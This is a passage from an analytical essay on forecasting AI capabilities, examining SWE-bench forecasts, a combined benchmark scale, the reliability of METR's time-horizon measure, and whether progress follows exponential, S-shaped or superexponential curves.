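The two best methods started from the release date. The date doesn't itself affect scores, but Pimpale and colleagues think it may reflect both growing computation and better algorithms, while computation alone doesn't account for the algorithms. The differences between methods are uncertain because each group contained few leading models and some test periods were only two months long.

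In February 2025, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by predicting Elo from date and then the benchmark score from Elo. PC-1 had done better in the backtest, but fewer of the newest models had the scores needed to calculate it. They made one forecast for agents with a simple scaffold and another for the best agents anyone had built. A scaffold is the program that lets a model run commands and edit files. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

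| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 87% | 81% |
| Simple agents, January 2026 | 54% | About 78% (February) |
| Best agents reach 90% | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | By April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The forecast for the best agents was good. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025 and no model scored higher until April, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores from There's AI For That, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high. A forecast that repeated the 62% from early 2025 would have been 19 points too low. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 93.9%, according to Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a tracker from April, so the forecast date for 90% was off by about a month at most.

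The forecast for simple agents was 24 points too low. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 78% with two plain scaffolds in February 2026. The comparison isn't exact because Pimpale and colleagues stopped their agents after 50 messages, but this limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the Mini-SWE-agent scaffold, 16 months before simple agents were forecast to reach 90%.

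Pimpale and colleagues had identified the likely reason beforehand. They warned that their forecasts could be too low because nearly all the models behind their fits had improved through larger or better initial training, while developers were just starting to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, a good scaffold helped a lot by making a model try several times or check its work. Newer models probably do more of this on their own, which would explain why simple agents nearly caught up with the best ones.

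The same benchmark produced another false plateau. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* plots nine scores that Anthropic reported between October 2024 and February 2026. The early steps gained 9 to 16 points each and the later ones less than 4, and the last score was 81.4%. Within about two months, Mythos Preview scored more than 12 points higher.

Six points is also close to the limit of what such a comparison can show. Inside Job lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 85%, a score missing from the other list's top entries. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, so the accuracy of a forecast depends partly on how testers run the benchmark.

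### One scale for many benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues borrowed their general measure from Chatbot Arena. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, builds one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit back into a fraction. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to all the scores at once. Two models can share the scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI uses the same method, with continuously updated data and different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

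Capability rose in a straight line over time, at about 0.55 units a year, even though the fit uses no dates and so doesn't force this pattern. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.65, which is also GPT-5's capability, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4.5, with a capability of 2.09, would score about 16%. At that rate, a leading model one year after GPT-5 would have a capability of 3.20 and score about 84%.

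That forecast requires a good estimate of the benchmark's difficulty, which is hardest to get for new benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the S-curve, so it is hard to tell where the curve will turn upward. According to the paper, this may have made its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high. If the difficulty estimate in the example were 0.2 units too high, the forecast would be 74% instead of 84%.

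A single number also leaves out what a model is good at. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Knowing which company will build the next model should therefore help in forecasting its coding score.

The paper backtests the trend once, by fitting a line to the best models up to September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The line came out slightly too low. The cutoff date was chosen to make the test hard, because OpenAI was just introducing reasoning models. Every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. One backtest is limited evidence, and the paper's forecast of 4.4 units by October 2028 extends three times as far ahead.

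Forecasters want to know when a trend has changed so they can stop extending it. The paper tested a method for detecting such changes on simulated data. When the speed of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change. A forecaster who switched to a new trend at every alarm would often abandon one that still held.

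### Small steps and large ones

Fits predict best when the new model differs little from the models they were fitted to. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests one of the smallest possible steps, from earlier to later versions of a model within a single training run. It fits a power law to a smoother stand-in for accuracy, measured on the earlier versions, and extends it to a later version left out of the fit. The predictions held up on AIME, a mathematics contest, both during initial training and during the later stage that teaches a model to reason. The stand-in and real accuracy also ranked versions of a model in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.84 over five benchmarks. But a developer who wants to predict accuracy itself still has to convert the stand-in into a score, which can introduce error.

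Thomas and colleagues also found that recent scores predict better than old ones on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems. They predicted an unchanged model's score for the next month from its score in a single earlier month, and the error was more than twice as large when that month was a year old as when it was the latest. A forecast for a new model has this error plus any error from changes in the model.

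Over very short steps, it is hard to forecast better than by repeating the latest score. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked AI models to forecast how the best score so far would develop during a run. On its scale, zero means no better than repeating the last value. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.05, both too close to zero to call them worse. More information did not help, and GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were 27% larger with the full context of a run than with only the curve. Where scores had gone flat, the models forecast gains that did not happen.

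A new training method makes the step larger, but how much it reduces a forecast's accuracy seems to depend on what the forecaster is predicting. The trend in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, on a scale that combines dozens of benchmarks, was only slightly too low after a year, despite the arrival of reasoning models. The forecast for simple agents, on one benchmark and over about the same length of time, was 24 points too low.

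## Does the yardstick keep its meaning as systems improve?

A forecaster can extend a trend only if every point on it measures the same thing, which is hard to guarantee with AI tests. According to Costa, a score depends on the AI system, the version of the test, the program and computing power that testers give the system, and whoever marks the answers. If any of the other factors changes, the score can change even when the system stays the same.

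METR's time horizon is a good case to examine because many forecasts extrapolate it, including the one Cotra soon called too conservative, and because METR has published much of its data and several of its own doubts about the measure.

### From task lengths to a horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid times, so it used an expert's estimate.

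An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where σ again turns a logit into a fraction. A computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives

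80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be three hours.

| Task length for people | Chance of success, slope 0.6 | Chance of success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
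| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

The middle column is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they do an hour's work.

### How firm the hours are

In March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on the test, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much these figures depend on the analyst's choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry wanted to know what else might change them.

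Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters most. METR had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed its high scores on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

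The estimated 50% horizon also depends on the slope of the fitted curve. AI agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which is nearly impossible under METR's formula when the slope is steep. In the table's example, an agent with a slope of 1 should fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts, while one with a slope of 0.6 should fail about once in 53. A few such failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which can lengthen the 50% horizon. Barry tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

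For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the alternatives Barry tried gave estimates within METR's published ranges, which are very wide.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. METR is likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks it rates as longest, so the leading models' horizons are probably too long. One correction lowers them by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

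These errors look smaller when a forecaster converts them into dates. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, so a factor of two equals about four months of progress and a 35% reduction equals less than three. Errors of that size are tolerable for someone asking when AI will handle month-long tasks, but probably not for someone deciding whether today's model can safely do a day's work unsupervised.

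### Errors that leave the trend alone

If METR overstated every task length by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. The error would affect the doubling time only if the factor varied with task length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this in November by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

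That increase is about the same size as the reduction Barry estimated for noisy task lengths. If both corrections are right and independent, their combined effect on the horizon is between a 10% reduction and a 3% increase.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would affect the doubling time. METR may have timed stronger engineers on harder tasks, which would make the measured task lengths rise more slowly than they would for an average engineer. If the measured length rose only 1.8-fold whenever the average engineer's time doubled, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 111 days, and AI would be progressing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

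Changing the tasks seems to affect the slope more. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR judged the new set better overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". Costa compared the seven systems in his record that had results on both versions. The slope of their new log horizons against their old ones was 1.206, so a system with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, without any change in the systems.

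Seven systems are too few to establish this precisely. The 95% interval for Costa's slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true change could be very small. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems with results on both versions. A forecaster who joins old results to new ones without comparing the two versions on the same systems could mistake a change in the test for an acceleration in AI.

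### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's chart, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI, and found that the first is much easier.

Using a method from educational testing, Nguyen and Fithian gave every task a difficulty and every AI an ability, much as the *Rosetta Stone* paper did with whole benchmarks. They then looked at how a task's difficulty changes with the time it takes a person. METR's formula assumes a straight line, in which each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead. Their curve was almost flat between about two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely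 more difficult for an AI than one that takes three.

This matters for a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length adds a quarter of a unit of difficulty within the flat stretch and one unit outside it, and that the best AI gains one unit of ability every four months. Each tenfold step is about 3.3 doublings, so the AI would cross the first step, within the flat stretch, in a little over three months, but would need more than 13 months for the second, outside it.

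Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to some families of tasks and tested them on others. On all 12 measures they used, both of their models predicted success better than a straight-line model that slightly improved on METR's. Most of the gain came from predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The methods give almost the same estimates of what the strongest current AIs can do, so the bend mainly changes what the earlier part of the trend means.

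The abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's formula may therefore have been measuring general ability at software tasks, expressed in hours. That would support extending the line, because ability has risen steadily. But reading a point on the extended line as "an AI that does a month of work" requires converting ability into hours. To do that, a forecaster has to know how difficulty grows with task length, which nobody has measured for month-long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay linear at that length.

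A task's length also leaves out much of what makes the task hard for a particular AI. All of an AI's attempts at the same task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas the straight-line model predicts about 60%.

Defining the time horizon differently can greatly change the speed of the trend. METR requires the same success rate from AIs at every task length, although people also succeed less often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI still succeeds more often than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons were doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

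Suppose people have a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.5, while an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8. Their success curves cross at 6.3 hours, where both succeed about 28% of the time. If the AI's slope improves from 0.8 to 0.6 and its 50% horizon stays at two hours, the curves cross at 64 hours. If the slopes become equal, the curves never cross, and the horizon defined by their crossing is infinite. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly matched the human slope, so there may be little further progress for this measure to track.

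METR objects that its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, which makes human performance look worse than it should. The post's fit to those results gives people about a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and about 3% on a month-long one, which is far longer than any task METR timed. These rates are strange benchmarks for "human level", but a fixed 50% success rate is also strange if few people would reach it.

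### One main supplier of measurements

Independent measurements would help settle which definition is more useful, but there are few. Costa's record of AI progress up to August 2026 contains 71 quantitative results, and 52 of them, or 73%, come from METR's programme. By a standard index, the record is more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half the results. If METR's choice of tasks favours one kind of AI, all 52 results share that bias, and more results from METR won't reveal it. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the 73% isn't an estimate for the whole field. He doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible.

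Structural modellers have the further problem that only seven systems in Costa's sample have both a computation estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 systems with public weights have a computation estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Most of the closed systems lack a computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. The seven are therefore all closed systems released before 2026.

### Tasks that a program can mark

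METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR warns that most jobs aren't like this. Its testers also know little about a project before they start, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

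Developers train recent models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's test consists mostly of such work, which this training improves fastest. If the gap between models' performance on checkable work and on other work grows, the test will become less representative even if its tasks stay the same.

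METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, with rougher data. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields, which offers some reassurance about the trend, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In video understanding, Nguyen and Fithian report that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to what AIs could do, so a one-hour horizon means little there.

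By May 2026 the original set also had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. The best public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours where success was easy to check, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

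They also tried tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

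Nobody has converted those verbal grades into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. For now, a forecaster can extrapolate a numerical trend for checkable work, but can say only that judgement is improving, without giving a doubling time.

### Twelve minutes at OpenAI

Naam tries to show what the missing measurement would look like by comparing with OpenAI and Google, which gave ratios of 33 and 41 at 80% success. In another comparison, he gives the leading AI system a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026 and says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies actual horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

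The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's hours, not from a METR measurement. Results from Kinniment and colleagues allow a rough check. They found horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the 80% horizon would be only about 2.7 hours.

| 80% horizon in autumn 2026 | Length |
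|---|---|
| Leading system, converted from the index | 26.7 hours |
| OpenAI's system, converted from the index | About 6.6 hours |
| Best public system, from METR's 27 hours and a slope of 0.6 | About 2.7 hours |
| OpenAI's own research work | About 12 minutes |
| Google's own work | About 9 minutes |

On these figures, the 133-fold gap is the product of two smaller gaps. The converted horizon is about ten times METR's, and METR's is about 13 times OpenAI's. Only the second gap involves the difference between tests and real work. The split is rough because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones, and a steeper slope would lengthen METR's 80% horizon. If that horizon were twice as long, the two factors would be about 5 and 27. Either way, Naam has good reason to distrust the extrapolated figure.

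OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. Drawing on its data, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours, which fits an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if the slope is again about 0.6.

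Results varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If tasks of both kinds were equally long, these success rates would imply horizons differing by a factor of more than 50, compared with Naam's factor of 33. A company's average horizon therefore depends heavily on which jobs its staff give to the agents.

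The companies' horizons and METR's also measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks come from employees, who usually know the project well. If a newcomer needed three times as long as an employee, an employee's 12 minutes would be 36 by METR's measure, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to 11. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite test of success. Some of the gap therefore comes from differences in measurement, but no one can work out how much from the ratio.

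Naam lists three objections that people have made to his argument. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert, and METR's own results give that objection some support. Another is that some tasks inside the companies may be impossible, even for a perfect AI. Impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, those impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of ten, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.8. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no AI can reach 80%, so there is no 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's ratio, but it could not explain why the 50% horizon is around two hours at OpenAI and up to 27 hours on METR's tasks.

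The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This can't explain the ratio of 33, because Naam compares OpenAI's horizon with a converted figure for the same model. It could help explain the 133, which uses the leading system from any company. Outsiders have little evidence on Anthropic's lead. METR was free to share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers, but Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

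For forecasting, whether the gap grows matters more than how large it is. If the ratio stayed at 33, real-world milestones would arrive about five doublings late, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, and forecasters could allow for the delay. But Naam says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, METR's trend overstates how fast the horizon for real work is growing, as well as how long it is.

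The record covers only four months at one company, and the work was changing during that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, says that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If two-hour tasks in October were harder than two-hour tasks in June, the horizon would understate the agents' progress. How capable a system appears also depends on the definition used. In the September report, OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but a system can meet that description and still have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

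One way to keep the measure fixed is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how long the task should take, and it includes the effect of people directing the model, which a time horizon leaves out. So far it covers only one task, whose result a computer can time.

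## Can past data tell which curve AI progress is on?

A forecaster who accepts METR's time horizons as a measure still has to decide which curve to extend. Growth may be exponential, with a fixed doubling time, or superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. It may also follow an S-curve and level off.

The table shows three invented curves for an AI time horizon. The exponential doubles every six months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 800 minutes, and each doubling on the superexponential takes 10% less time than the last.

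| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 69 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 4 | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 5 | 17 hours | 9 hours | 48 hours |
| 6 | 68 hours | 12 hours | 1,650 hours |

For the first four years, the other two curves stay within 20% of the exponential. Real measurements are much less precise than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its estimates, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes with a range of 170 to 729, or about a factor of two in each direction. A forecaster in year four therefore could not tell from the data which of the three curves was right. Even in year five, the S-curve and the exponential differ by less than a factor of two. The difference becomes obvious only in year six, when the forecast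 is no longer needed.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's published doubling time has fallen from about seven months in March 2025 to 131 days (about 4.3 months) in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November. These estimates cover different periods and use different tasks, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that growth is superexponential.

| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | Five hours becomes, after a year |
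|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 86 hours |
| November 2026 | Latest estimate, new tasks | About 3.6 months | 50 hours |

The estimated doubling time fell from seven months to 131 days because of two changes. Excluding systems from before 2023 reduced it to 165 days on the old tasks, and the new tasks accounted for most of the remaining drop. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The 95% interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, so it nearly includes the 165-day estimate from the old tasks.

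The January revision also gave a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024, shorter than the 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. So the most recent pace may not have quickened at all during 2026. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to the best public models' 27 hours a year later would imply an even longer doubling time of about five months, but the tasks changed in between.

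### Whether the trend changed in 2024

The better-supported claim is that progress sped up once, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. It backtested the curves from a series of cutoff dates, judging them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months.

On three of the four measures (METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and it showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind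 of work. It also has only a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone undetected.

Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate, because several curves that keep bending upwards predicted about as well as the two lines. The data therefore fit both a steady pace after one speed-up and a pace that keeps quickening, but these lead to very different forecasts. If a horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows tenfold in one year, about 400-fold in two and nearly four-million-fold in three.

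A forecaster in 2024 would have needed about a year of data to notice that progress had sped up. Suppose the doubling time changed from seven months to four on 1 January. By July, horizons would have been 2.8 times as long instead of 1.8 times, which is too small a difference to notice when each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two. By the end of the year, they would have been eight times as long instead of 3.3 times. New record-holders also come along only every few months. Forecasters couldn't have used the two-line model either, because fitting a slope takes more than one model and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024.

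METR's original paper of March 2025 mentioned that the pace might have quickened in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only about six systems supported the faster figure. In August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, the doubling time on METR's old tasks was 109 days for the whole period since 2024, shorter than either of his yearly figures. Adding a few more models, and possibly fitting the line differently, had changed the estimate again.

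Thinking about causes didn't produce a reliable forecast in this case. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that much larger reinforcement-learning runs would make progress very fast in 2025, with horizons of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, which was above the old trend line but well below what those arguments had suggested.

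### A turning point in June 2025

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted a plateau about as well as continued growth. They are the University of Pennsylvania team whose S-curve became a standard example of a failed prediction. They fitted

*h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

to 15 record-setting models, where *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the S-shaped function. The curve's turning point, where growth in minutes per month stops increasing, came out at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

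The S-curve's typical error on METR's horizons was about five minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they chose the S-curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to logarithms. When a fit is scored in minutes, a 20-minute error on a two-hour horizon counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds. An analyst who cares about the growth rate over seven years would want both errors to count.

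Their argument also rests on the idea that AI ability is the quality of the base model multiplied by the quality of its reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. On this account, base models improved quickly until making them larger became too expensive. Training models to reason then produced a second wave of rapid improvement, as new technologies often do at first, and the two waves together looked like one exponential. In their fitted model, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there was another breakthrough of similar size.

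They also prove a more general result for a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially until the first turning point, more slowly after each one, and flattens after the last. On this view, extending METR's straight line means assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving at the usual rate, and extrapolators could accept that description. But the proof doesn't match the record very well, because every turning point in the simplified version slows growth, whereas METR's horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. The fitted version avoids this problem by counting reasoning only for models trained to do it.

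The statistical support for the two-part model is weak. The version with two S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for the version with two exponentials, and Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But METR's plain exponential, which is the two-exponential model with the reasoning part set to zero, had an error of 340. If the two-exponential model had been fitted to the same target, its error could not have been higher than that. The eightfold gap between the two exponential models must be mostly because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to passes and failures on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons.

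All these fits were in-sample, as Ge and colleagues note. They say they wanted to locate the turning point rather than give accurate forecasts. They call continued exponential growth plausible and ask others to check which models forecast better as data come in.

The single S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. This curve turned around June 2025, when the record was between o3's 94 minutes and Grok 4's 109, so its ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the same version of METR's tasks, though the estimate's range went as low as 110. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Even if the change raised the ceiling by as much, to about 310 minutes, 12 hours is more than double that.

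The two-part model is harder to judge, because its forecast stayed close to METR's original line until about July 2026. Extending GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes at a seven-month doubling time gives roughly six hours for that month. Past its turning point, reasoning can at most double the total, so the model allows for perhaps 12 hours, plus whatever growth the base models had left. METR measured 27 hours in November, well above that, though on different tasks. This forecast seems to have been too low as well, but that doesn't rule out the idea behind it, because someone can always add a third S-curve for whatever kept progress going in 2026. The model would then again predict a plateau a year or so ahead.

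### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project published its scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One of the model's methods started from METR's time horizons and assigned much of its probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes about a tenth less time than the one before.

The project had two main reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in a sense, an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Second, each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. A person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, but someone who can do a one-minute task may be unable to do a two-minute one that requires planning.

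The assumption has a drastic consequence. If the first doubling takes *T* months and every later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, then all the doublings there could ever be take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, no matter how short it was at the start. The next table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year.

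| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling a tenth shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

Starting from an AI that can do one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks delays the predicted date by almost five years with exponential growth, but by less than a year with superexponential growth. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the model on these grounds in June 2025, arguing that the assumption of shrinking doubling times drove the result and that METR's data did little to support that assumption. The table supports the first claim, since under superexponential growth the measured starting point has little effect on the predicted date.

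The project replied by defending its reasons for expecting a speed-up, while accepting some of the technical criticism and correcting the model. The defence has some force, since a forecaster who leaves out superexponential growth is also making an assumption. But both reasons concern what must happen eventually, and neither shows that the doublings should already be shortening at horizons of an hour, or that each should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 2%. At 2%, the series adds up to 50*T*, or about 21 years instead of four.

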